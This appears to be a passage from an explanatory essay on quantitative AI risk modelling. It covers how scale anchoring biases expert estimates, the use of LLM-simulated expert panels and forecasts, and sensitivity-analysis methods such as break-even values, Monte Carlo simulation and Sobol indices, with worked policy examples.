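
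Some of that 9-point difference may be chance. If individual answers have an SD of 14 points in each group, the standard error of the difference is

**SE = 14 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 4 points**

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 17 points. The modeller can then treat the two scales as equally likely to give the right average, and use the midpoint of 16.5%. The extra uncertainty, after removing the part of the difference that chance would produce, is

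**extra SD = ½ × √(d² − SE²)**

where d is the difference between the groups. Here it is ½ × √(81 − 16), or about 4 points. If d is smaller than SE, the modeller sets the extra SD to zero. If the estimate already had an SD of 5 points from other sources, the total is √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4 points.

This addition is necessary if the modeller works from a single average and a range around it. A modeller who has averaged the full distributions of all 50 experts shouldn't add it, because that mixture already includes the difference between the groups. Either way, the calculation covers only the two scales tested, and a third might have moved the answers further.

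Most expert panels are too small for this comparison. With six people in each group and the same spread of answers, the confidence interval for a 9-point difference would run from about −9 to 27 points, so even a large anchoring effect could go unnoticed. Detecting a 9-point difference four times out of five would take about 38 people per group. Having each expert assess several policies on the same version of the form, as in the slider experiment, helps if their errors differ between policies. Another option is to try both versions on a larger group of forecasters before the panel meets. Forecasters may respond to the scale more strongly than specialists do, but a large gap between the versions would be a good reason to redesign the form.

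## Can language models supply the estimates instead?

An LLM can answer the same question on twenty versions of a form, which no panel of experts would tolerate. Human panels are also slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A model of a single kind of attack, with ten inputs at five levels of AI capability, required each expert to give up to 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for every one. The researchers built nine such models, which needed thousands of estimates, so they also tried simulating experts with an LLM.

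### A risk model with simulated experts

Their models follow a method that the organisation SaferAI published in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a form of attack, such as a criminal group that holds a small company's data to ransom.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success is a chain of steps, each conditional on the one before.
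3. Estimate every input without AI, using incident reports, statistics and expert review.
4. Choose a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI, as an indicator for each input.
5. Ask experts what the input would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.
6. Repeatedly draw values from the experts' distributions and combine them into a distribution of yearly damage. Each draw takes all its inputs from one expert, so the result keeps the experts' disagreements.

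Here is an invented example of the arithmetic:

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| **Yearly damage** | **$20 million** | **$65 million** |

If a safeguard stopped AI from increasing the number of attempts and changed nothing else, the damage with AI would fall by a third, to $43 million. Someone still has to judge whether the safeguard would do that.

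If benchmarks are used as indicators, the modeller can update the inputs for a more capable AI from its score, without another panel. The weak point is how well the benchmark matches the input. The cybersecurity models rely on two hacking benchmarks, even for steps such as tricking employees, for which the researchers found no suitable test. The method also isn't an agreed standard. The EU's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on what that means.

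In step 5, the nine human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five characters with different cybersecurity backgrounds. The prompts told it to analyse the benchmark task, consider the lowest and highest plausible values, check for over- and underconfidence, and then give an estimate. One human expert checked the results for implausible numbers.

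### How closely did the two agree?

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. As a result, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

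The gap gets so big because the model multiplies attackers, attempts and damage together. If an LLM's estimate of each is 60% lower than the humans', its expected damage is 0.4³, or about 6%, of theirs, even if their estimates of the chance of success are the same.

The lower estimates aren't necessarily worse. The simulated experts gave less weight to AI's success on hacking puzzles because puzzles differ from real attacks, and human forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the biology trial. Other answers look like mistakes. For some inputs, the LLM gave a smaller increase for an AI that could solve harder tasks, although the prompt explained that this AI could solve the easier ones too. One of the human experts also made a mistake, giving a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing.

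The gap varies between LLMs, so a modeller can't correct for it with a standard adjustment. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, Claude Opus 4.1 gave *higher* quantities than the humans did for the most capable AI, while GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the humans'.

They also repeated a study in which two human panels had estimated how much AI would help people develop malware. The panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates were only 5 points from the first panel's, but this closeness would not make them accurate if the second panel was right.

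To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz had simulated panels predict the scores of AI systems on three hacking benchmarks, given the scores of other systems. For the two most capable LLMs, the correlation with the true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average. This is good evidence that LLMs can use a dossier, but weaker evidence that they can make estimates about criminals, for whom there is no published table of results to extrapolate from. The panels' ranges were also unreliable, containing the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

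### Five experts or one?

Giving an LLM five job titles doesn't produce five independent opinions. In the repeated ransomware study, different characters on the same LLM differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, while the same character on different LLMs differed by 4.8. After the characters had seen a summary of each other's answers, the difference between characters fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between LLMs was still 4.4. The final spread within a simulated panel is therefore a poor guide to how wrong the panel might be.

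Suppose each simulated expert is typically off by 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.95. Averaging five of them reduces the typical error to 9.8 points, and averaging a thousand reduces it to 9.7. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier for human experts, averaging five would reduce it to 7.7.

Some studies go further and put the whole panel in one prompt. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* instructed a single LLM to set up five judges, including an experienced foresight analyst, and rate how severe and plausible various harms from AI-generated media would be. The resulting ratings are closer to one person's idea of what a committee would say than to the judgements of an actual committee.

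Using LLMs from several companies helps, but they probably learned from much of the same text, so they may share errors. Human experts share errors too, so a fair comparison would measure the errors of LLM panels and expert panels on questions with measured answers.

### Predicting measured effects

LLMs can be good at ranking effects. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects in survey experiments on Americans. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which can't have been in GPT-4's training data, but low for field experiments, which test interventions in real settings.

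Correlation doesn't measure errors in size. The three invented forecasts discussed earlier have a correlation of exactly 1 with the true effects, even though each forecast is more than double the true effect. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports on a system that predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure errors in size either. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may also have been in the LLM's training data.

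The best evidence on size comes from Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* Six LLMs read the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and forecast the results without access to the web. The main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the six, forecast the 862 effects from the 21 most recent papers:

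| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 SD | 0.098 SD | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 SD | 0.122 SD | 0.035 |

These errors look small partly because the effects were small. Guessing zero every time gives a mean squared error of 0.040, so a typical effect was about 0.2 SD (the square root of 0.040). Astra's typical error, measured the same way, was about 0.15 SD, or nearly three-quarters of the typical effect. Some of that error is chance variation in the studies themselves. Removing it, where the papers gave enough information, lowers the ratio to about 60%.

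The forecasts needed little shrinking. For three of the newest LLMs, the measured effect rose by 0.86 to 0.90 SD for every 1 SD increase in the forecast, whereas Vivalt recommends halving human forecasts. For five of the six LLMs, the 80% ranges contained between 75% and 83% of the results, much better than most human experts did in the tests described earlier. But the humans answered different questions, so neither comparison is direct.

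To reduce the risk that the LLMs had already seen the results, Vivalt used only papers whose results first appeared after each LLM's knowledge cut-off, and searched talks, abstracts and news reports for earlier leaks. Vivalt also told the LLMs to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the sample but did flag some in papers already excluded for leaks, so this check can work. The forecasts still beat the average-effect guess after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those forecast most accurately. These checks make leakage an unlikely explanation for the overall result.

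Selection is a bigger concern for anyone applying this to AI policy. The plans yielded 14,103 questions, but most were excluded because nobody could match them to a result in the paper. The studies that remained had detailed plans, and the LLMs tended to do better when the plan was longer. A bill that leaves enforcement to a future regulator lacks much of that detail, so LLMs may do worse at estimating its effects.

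These LLMs also estimated the effect directly, whereas some researchers have LLMs play survey respondents, with and without an intervention, and compare the answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that realistic-looking answers are only weakly related to accurate effects, and that choosing the most realistic set-up can make the effects less accurate. The mismatch was larger for behaviour than for attitudes, which is a problem when estimating the effects of policies meant to change what companies and criminals do.

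### Automated forecasts of catastrophe

LLMs can forecast risks that no trial will measure, such as an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard launched in September 2026. Every week, four LLMs search the web and estimate the chance of various disasters, and the dashboard shows the median. At launch, the median estimate was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 6% chance by the end of 2050. Human experts had given a 2% chance by 2050 when asked a similar question.

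For 2050, the individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. A modeller choosing a baseline should try both ends, since a policy that removes a fixed share of the risk would be worth five times as much at 7.5% as at 1.5%. All four LLMs at launch came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so even this range may be too narrow.

The dashboard also includes forecasts for smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees this as an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and may learn from them about the larger risks.

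For AIRO's conditional forecasts, each LLM predicts the top score on an index of AI capabilities six months ahead, then forecasts the risks assuming a higher or lower score. When an LLM assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. A high score might also be a sign of heavy investment or weak regulation, so this increase doesn't measure the effect of speeding up AI by the same amount. The institute's launch paper also includes preliminary forecasts for policy scenarios, which need to be interpreted with the same care.

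The case for trusting language models' estimates rests mainly on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasts about real events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolating their performance. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline", though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. By November, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

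Some of that accuracy may come from seeing market prices, which a policy modeller won't have for a question such as how many hospitals an audit law would protect. About half of ForecastBench's question types come from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the current market price for those questions. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, clearly beat that price after allowing for the number of tests.

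### Policies that nobody has tried

Accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that LLMs did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier. Specialists there expected gradual improvement but thought LLMs were still behind the top superforecasters.

AI is also unusually hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, but it solved one. LLMs' estimates of baseline risk could therefore be too low, like those of human forecasters.

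LLMs do have one advantage on questions of cause and effect. A modeller can ask an LLM to estimate the outcome with and without a law in each possible history, such as the earlier example of a disaster before the vote. Ten yes-or-no facts about the world make 1,024 histories, which are too many for a human panel to assess but only moderately expensive to put to an LLM. At least one company does something similar, although no study shows how well it works. The institute is testing this approach in the strategy game Freeciv, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe the true effect.

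Simulated panels are also easy to rerun when a question needs rewording or new evidence appears, whereas reconvening a human panel could take months. In the repeated ransomware study, both simulated panels gave ransom payments that were far too low. According to the form, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. In their written reasoning, most of the simulated experts had started from the product of these figures, $165,000, although the question was only about victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. They also gave GPT-5.1 newer observations for a study of melting ice sheets, which lowered its median estimates by 11% to 28%.

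Repetition won't reveal an error that the LLM makes every time. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, Astra's forecasts changed by an average of 0.011 SD, but their average error was 0.098 SD, about nine times as large. Changing the prompt made little difference to accuracy. A modeller who used the spread between runs as the range of uncertainty would be badly overconfident.

A modeller with hundreds of inputs to estimate could reasonably start with LLMs from several companies and save the human experts for quantities such as the number of attackers, and for steps that depend on how people would respond to the policy. The experts should answer before they see the LLMs' figures, as they should with any earlier estimate based on judgement.

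## Does the conclusion depend on the guessed numbers?

After a modeller has shrunk the forecasts and widened the ranges, some of the model's inputs will still be guesses. Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see how much the output or the recommendation changes. If the same option stays best for every plausible value of a guessed input, the decision-maker can choose that option without knowing the true value.

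This invented example compares two security policies. Policy A is a strict rule that many companies would evade, and policy B is a light one that most would follow. Each year there is a 1% risk of an AI-enabled attack that would cost $200 billion.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction | 30% | 10% |
| Compliance (share of the risk reached) | 60% | 90% |
| Expected benefit | $360 million | $180 million |
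| Cost | $300 million | $100 million |
| **Net benefit** | **$60 million** | **$80 million** |

The government can adopt A, B or neither, and B is ahead by $20 million. Suppose good studies of similar light rules exist, so B's reduction and compliance are well known. The risk, A's reduction and A's compliance are guesses.

### One input at a time

The simplest test changes one input and leaves the others alone. This table uses the lowest and highest values that the experts consider realistic:

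| Input | Range | A's net benefit | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk | 0.2% to 3% | −$228 million to +$780 million | $1,008 million |
| A's reduction | 5% to 60% | −$240 million to +$420 million | $660 million |
| A's compliance | 40% to 80% | −$60 million to +$180 million | $240 million |

The ranking of the inputs depends entirely on their ranges. If the modeller had instead moved each input up and down by 10%, A's net benefit would have run from $24 million to $96 million in all three rows, because the formula multiplies the inputs together.

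*Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis*, cost-estimating guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, says that varying inputs by a subjective plus or minus percentage is not a valid test. Pannell (1996), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Normative Economic Models*, also advises against varying every input by the same 10% or 20%, and suggests using each input's realistic minimum and maximum, or an 80% confidence interval.

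### Break-even values

A range for an input can be hard to agree on. The modeller can avoid some of the disagreement by calculating the input's break-even value, which is the value at which the recommendation would change.

Each percentage point of A's reduction is worth $12 million, so A needs a reduction of 25% to cover its cost of $300 million. To match B, it also needs to earn B's $80 million, which takes 31.7%. The other values follow in the same way:

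| Input | A covers its cost above | A overtakes B above |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk | 0.83% | 1.11% |
| A's reduction | 25% | 31.7% |
| A's compliance | 50% | 63.3% |

The experts then only have to judge whether the true value is above or below the threshold. Pannell gives an example from a model of farms in Western Australia, in which sheep pasture was the most profitable use of one type of soil. Crops would have matched it only if the wheat price had risen by 50% or the wool price had fallen by 80%. A farmer who thinks such changes are very unlikely can keep the sheep without forecasting either price.

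The margin is much smaller in the policy example. A panel whose best guess for A is 30% can't say with any confidence that the true reduction is below 31.7%.

Break-even values also depend on the other inputs. The next table shows how high the risk must be for A to beat B:

| A's reduction | A beats B if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 15% or less | No value is high enough |
| 20% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 1.1% |
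| 40% | 0.67% |

If the assumed risk is 15%, A removes the same share of it as B but costs three times as much, so a higher risk doesn't strengthen the case for A.

If the panel's forecast is too optimistic, a sensitivity test could lead people to argue about the wrong input. Suppose comparable rules have reduced risks by 10% on average, and the modeller shrinks both forecasts halfway towards that figure. B's reduction stays at 10%, but A's falls from 30% to 20%, which turns its gain of $60 million into a loss of $60 million. A would now overtake B only if the risk were above 3.3%, which is outside the experts' range, so no risk within that range would change the choice. The modeller should therefore correct forecasts for known biases before testing the model.

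### A big swing can leave the choice unchanged

The risk had the largest swing in the one-at-a-time test, but that test looked only at A. If the modeller tracks the difference between A and B instead, A's reduction becomes the more important guess. It moves the difference from −$320 million to +$340 million, a swing of $660 million, because B doesn't benefit if A works better than expected. The risk moves the difference from −$164 million to +$340 million, a smaller swing of $504 million, because a higher risk makes B more valuable too.

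Sometimes even a large swing in the results doesn't affect the choice between policies. If both policies cost $300 million, A would be better than B at every level of risk, because it removes 18% of the risk and B removes 9%. Uncertainty about the level of risk could still affect whether either policy is worth having. The modeller therefore needs to list the options, including doing nothing, before deciding which inputs matter.

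A change in which option is best may also matter very little. If A's reduction turned out to be 32%, A would overtake B by only $4 million, so having chosen B would cost almost nothing. Similarly, in Pannell's farm model, any crop area between 40% and 70% of the farm earns within $5,000 of the maximum profit.

To see how costly a mistake could be, the modeller can compare all the options at several values of the input:

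| Yearly risk | Neither | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0 | −$228 million | −$64 million |
| 1% | $0 | +$60 million | +$80 million |
| 3% | $0 | +$780 million | +$440 million |

Pannell recommends trying to fit the results to one of four kinds of advice:

- Do X, because it is best in almost any plausible case.
- Do X or Y depending on the circumstances, because choosing wrongly is expensive.
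- Do whichever you like, because choosing wrongly is cheap.
- If in doubt, do X, because wrongly choosing X costs much less than wrongly choosing Y.

The policy example is closest to the second. At a risk of 0.2%, choosing A instead of B would cost an extra $164 million, while at 3% choosing B would give up $340 million. If nobody can tell which value is right, the choice depends on how likely each one is, and the one-at-a-time test doesn't include probabilities.

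### Varying everything together

The test also leaves out cases where more than one guess changes at once. If all three guesses were at their lowest values, A would lose $292 million, and if all three were at their highest, it would gain $2,580 million. Both results are outside every range in the one-at-a-time table.

Testing every combination of input values soon becomes impractical. Pannell calculates that eight inputs with five values each would need 390,625 runs, which would take nine months at a minute per run. Faster computers help, but each additional input multiplies the number of runs by five.

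Monte Carlo simulation tries a random sample of the combinations instead:

1. Draw a value for every uncertain input from its probability distribution.
2. Calculate the net benefit of every option with those values.
3. Record the results and which option was best.
4. Repeat thousands of times.

Each draw must apply the same risk to both policies. Otherwise the simulation would sometimes compare policy A in a dangerous world with policy B in a safe one.

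Modellers usually draw each input from a smooth curve, but using three values per input makes the results easier to check. This table shows the probability of each value in brackets. The averages are still a 1% risk, a 30% reduction and 60% compliance.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk | 0.2% (25%) | 1% (65%) | 3% (10%) |
| A's reduction | 5% (30%) | 30% (45%) | 60% (25%) |
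| A's compliance | 40% (25%) | 60% (50%) | 80% (25%) |

With only 27 combinations, the modeller can calculate the exact results that a very long simulation would approach. If the inputs are independent, A still gains $60 million on average and B $80 million. But A loses money 55% of the time, compared with 25% for B. B is the best option 46% of the time and A 29%. In the other 25%, neither policy is worth adopting.

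A simulation with too few draws could rank A and B in the wrong order. With 1,000 draws, chance would typically move the estimated gap between them by about $11 million, more than half of the true gap of $20 million. With 10,000 draws, the typical error falls below $4 million. Extra draws reduce this sampling noise but don't make the experts' guesses more accurate.

### When the inputs move together

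The inputs may not be independent. If the main danger comes from AI models that policy A covers, a high risk and a large reduction would tend to go together. If it comes from skilled attackers who can get round the rule, a high risk would go with a small reduction. The table shows what happens if the link between the two is as strong as possible, with the same distribution for each input as before:

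| Link between risk and A's reduction | A's average | B's average | A best | B best | Neither best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$60 million | +$80 million | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| High risk with large reduction | +$192 million | +$80 million | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| High risk with small reduction | −$72 million | +$80 million | 11% | 64% | 25% |

A's average moves by $264 million without any change in views on how large the risk or the reduction might be. A weak link is enough to change the recommendation. If the first kind of link held in one draw out of six and the inputs were independent in the rest, A would average $82 million and overtake B.

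The middle row also shows why the option most likely to be best isn't always the one to choose. B is best slightly more often, but A's average gain is more than twice as large because A does extremely well in the few cases where the risk is 3%. A decision-maker who wants the highest average gain should choose A, though one who would have to defend a loss might still prefer B.

If the experts have estimated A's reduction at each level of risk, the simulation can include the link between the two by drawing the risk first and then the reduction for that level of risk.

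### Which guess causes the uncertainty?

A simulation shows how uncertain the result is, but not which inputs the uncertainty comes from. Sobol indices measure that uncertainty as variance, the square of the standard deviation, and divide it among the inputs.

The first-order index of an input is

**S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)**

where Y is the model's output, X is the input, and E[Y | X] is the average output when X has a particular value. To calculate it for the risk, the modeller first finds A's average net benefit at each of the three risk levels, which is −$228 million, $60 million and $780 million. The variance of those averages, weighted by their probabilities, is about 72,600 (in millions of dollars, squared). A's total variance is about 181,600, so the index is 0.40. Learning the true risk would remove 40% of the variance on average.

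The total index is

**T = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] ÷ Var(Y)**

This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned every input except X. It is larger than the first-order index when inputs interact. In the policy model, A's reduction matters far more if the risk is 3% than if it is 0.2%, so part of the variance belongs to the two inputs jointly. For a model with three inputs, *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) writes the total index of the first as

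**T₁ = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃**

where S₁₂ is the share due to the interaction of inputs 1 and 2, and so on. The first-order indices add up to at most one, but the total indices can add up to more, because each shared part counts once for every input involved. These readings assume independent inputs. The results for the policy example are:

| Input | A's net benefit: first-order | A's net benefit: total | A minus B: first-order | A minus B: total |
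|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| A's reduction | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| A's compliance | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

As in the one-at-a-time test, the risk has the most effect on the size of A's gain, while A's reduction has the most effect on whether A beats B. A modeller who reports only the first two columns would lead researchers to study the risk, even though the decision depends more on A's reduction.

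The output can also be a yes-or-no result. If Y is 1 when A is the best of the three options and 0 otherwise, the first-order indices are 0.38 for A's reduction, 0.16 for the risk and 0.09 for compliance.

*Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) explains that an input's two indices are equal only if its effect simply adds to the effects of the other inputs. It also says that modellers often simplify a model by fixing any input whose total index is small. Compliance looks like a candidate. Fixing it at 60% leaves both policies' averages unchanged but lowers the chance that A is best from 29% to 23%. Whether that is acceptable depends on which result the decision-maker will use.

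### The ranges are guesses too

Every method so far relies on the experts' ranges, which are often too narrow. Suppose the experts had been surer about the risk and had given it a 25% chance of being 0.8%, a 50% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 1.2%. The risk's first-order index for A's net benefit would fall from 0.40 to 0.04, and the index for A's reduction would rise from 0.33 to 0.80. The experts' confidence alone would make the risk seem hardly worth studying.

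*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) discusses several ways to check whether the indices depend on the assumed input distributions, including recalculating them with different distributions. In the policy example, the modeller could double the width of each range and see whether the ranking of the inputs changes.

The probabilities given to unlikely values are worth checking separately. The experts gave a 10% chance that the risk is 3%. If they had said 20% and lowered the probability of the middle value by 10 percentage points, A would average $132 million and B $116 million, so the recommendation would switch from B to A. It is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish 10% from 20% here. It would be more honest to report that the choice depends on this probability than to present B as the winner.

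The research group Epoch AI ran this kind of check on an earlier model of how quickly AI might advance. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a simulation with 10,000 samples, then a second with a more aggressive distribution for the computing power needed to automate all productive tasks.

### The formula may be wrong

Changing the inputs can't reveal an error in the formula that connects them. The policy model assumes that an attack prevented at one company doesn't happen somewhere else. Suppose instead that the share of blocked attackers who succeed by another route equals the share of the risk that the policy doesn't reach. Under A, 40% of the prevented attacks would happen anyway, which would reduce its benefit to $216 million and leave a net loss of $84 million. B, which leaves attackers fewer alternatives, would still have a net gain of $62 million.

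The break-even value also changes. In the original formula, A covers its cost if compliance is above 50%, but if attackers switch, compliance must be above 71%. Testing every compliance rate from 0% to 100% in the original formula would not reveal this.

To test whether a conclusion depends on how the model is built, an analyst can build a second version and compare the recommendations. Changing the model can shift the results more than new data does. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents a revised model of when AI could fully automate coding. The median date moved by about three to five years, mainly because the forecasters changed how they modelled AI's effect on AI research. They report that these modelling changes affected their views more than the new evidence did.

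One of the forecasters then moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. This adds another judgement to a model already full of them, but it is better than assuming that the simulated range covers all the uncertainty. Readers can also see how large the adjustment was and remove it.

Models of attacks have a particular structural problem with steps that depend on each other. Jackson and colleagues note that simpler models of cybersecurity risk often treat inputs as independent or only weakly linked, whereas Bayesian networks set out how the probability of each event depends on others. A network could reflect that attackers who get through one defence are probably skilled enough to get through the next. But it needs many more numbers from the experts, who find it difficult to give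 well-calibrated ones.

### Errors that experts share

If the panel had also guessed B's reduction, drawing the two reductions independently in a simulation would mean assuming that the experts' errors were unrelated. In about half of the draws, an overestimate for one policy would come with an underestimate for the other. But people who are too optimistic about one security rule will probably be too optimistic about another.

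The modeller can represent a shared error by multiplying both reductions by the same factor. B then covers its cost only if the factor is above 0.56, and A only if it is above 0.83. Under Vivalt's rule of thumb, which is to halve every forecast, B loses $10 million and A loses $120 million. B still beats A, but the best choice is now to adopt neither, which a comparison of only the two policies would not show.

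Averaging can hide the opposite problem, which is that experts disagree about how the world works. In the next example, expert H thinks attacks are unlikely but easy to prevent, while expert J thinks they are likely and hard to prevent:

| | Expert H | Expert J | Average of their inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1% |
| A's reduction | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| A's net benefit | −$12 million | −$108 million | +$120 million |
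| B's net benefit | −$28 million | +$188 million | +$80 million |
| **Best option** | **Neither** | **B** | **A** |

Neither expert would choose A, yet A comes out best when the modeller averages their inputs. The averages combine J's concern about attacks with H's confidence in prevention, and neither expert holds both views. A simulation that picks an expert at random for the risk, and again separately for the reduction, has the same problem in half of its draws, because those draws pair one expert's risk with the other's reduction.

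The modeller should therefore run the model once with each expert's inputs, then compare or average the results. Averaging the two experts' results gives a loss of $60 million for A and a gain of $80 million for B. In a simulation, taking all the inputs in a draw from the same expert avoids combining mismatched inputs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports its forecasters' views separately.

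Running the model separately for each expert also shows what the experts need to discuss. If every expert's inputs lead to the same choice, they don't need to agree on the numbers, even if their estimates are far apart. H's and J's inputs lead to different choices, so they need to resolve their disagreement about both the risk and the reduction.

### Changing the structure of Epoch AI's GATE model

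*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the world economy. In the model, investment in AI increases automation, which raises output and pays for further investment. Epoch AI based the inputs on published evidence and expert opinion, and some of the ranges are extremely wide. For example, a constant that converts spending on hardware research into better hardware has a default of 0.192 and a range from 0.001 to 1,000.

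The model's website lets users change the inputs and compare the results. *GATE* acknowledges that testing plausible ranges can't fully address the model's structural limits, such as its simplified treatment of how workers change jobs. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe what happened when they changed part of the structure.

With the default settings, the model predicted that the world economy could grow by more than 20% a year once AI could do 30% of economically useful tasks. It predicted 23% growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. They therefore tested three optional additions that should slow growth:

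- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors don't know how much work AI will eventually be able to automate.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks.

With all three switched on, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and exceeded 30% near full automation. Potlogea and Ho also made it harder for automated tasks to make up for the remaining human ones, but this usually didn't prevent a large acceleration. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible in more scenarios than they had expected.

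But a prediction that survives these tests can still be wrong, because all versions of a model can share the same mistake. The default model's recommended investment in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Adding the first two brakes reduced this to about 15%, still far more than anyone was investing. Potlogea and Ho weren't sure why the gap was so large, and they accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

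They also warn that a modeller who keeps adding brakes may simply be forcing the model to give the desired answer. A modeller can guard against this by choosing the alternative structures before seeing their results, and by including some that push in the other direction. Some critics of GATE, for example, want it to include delays in adopting technology, while others want the AI in the model to improve itself faster.

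Epoch AI's documentation gives a more basic reason to change the inputs slightly. The software searches for the best pattern of investment and may fail to find it for some settings. If a tiny change in an input makes the result jump, the jump may be a calculation error rather than a finding about the economy.

### Formal tests of AI forecasts

In other AI forecasting models, a single guess can dominate the result. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points to one of the 33 inputs in the AI Futures model, which sets whether each doubling in the length of tasks that AI can complete is easier or harder than the last. Changing this input could move the date when AI fully automates coding from 2028 to 2049.

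A METR researcher built a model with only eight inputs, described as basically educated guesses, and tested them by fixing one at a time while drawing the others at random. The two inputs that delayed the median date most were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more efficient AI must become to automate further work. A high value for the first alone moved the median only to 2034. Only high values of both moved it past 2036, and changing one input while keeping the others at their central values would have missed that combination.

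Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, went further and calculated Sobol indices for a model of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more computing power or human researchers. In the model, this requires fast enough improvement in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research that AI produces per unit of computing power. Tadepalli measured each as a ratio that must exceed one.

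Most of the six inputs came from published estimates, and Tadepalli estimated one from data on how long tasks take skilled people. Tadepalli also had to choose ranges for the inputs and weights for conflicting sources. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. These are the first-order indices for whether they did:

| Input | Index |
|---|---|
| Growth in AI's efficiency | 0.45 |
| Growth in research staff | 0.11 |
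| How research work divides into short and long tasks | 0.02 |
| How easily one research task can make up for another | 0.02 |
| Share of AI's progress on longer tasks that comes from better software | 0.01 |
| Growth in the length of tasks that AI can do | 0.00 |
| **All inputs except efficiency, learned together** | **0.24** |

The last row gives the total index for efficiency. Learning all the other inputs would remove 24% of the variance, so the index is the remaining 76%. Growth in task length has an index of about zero even though it helps determine the first ratio. That ratio was above one in 85% of draws, so a somewhat higher or lower growth rate seldom changed the answer.

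Tadepalli warns that the 49% is a share of draws and not the probability of such an acceleration. Among other things, the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could be a major bottleneck. It also draws the six inputs independently.

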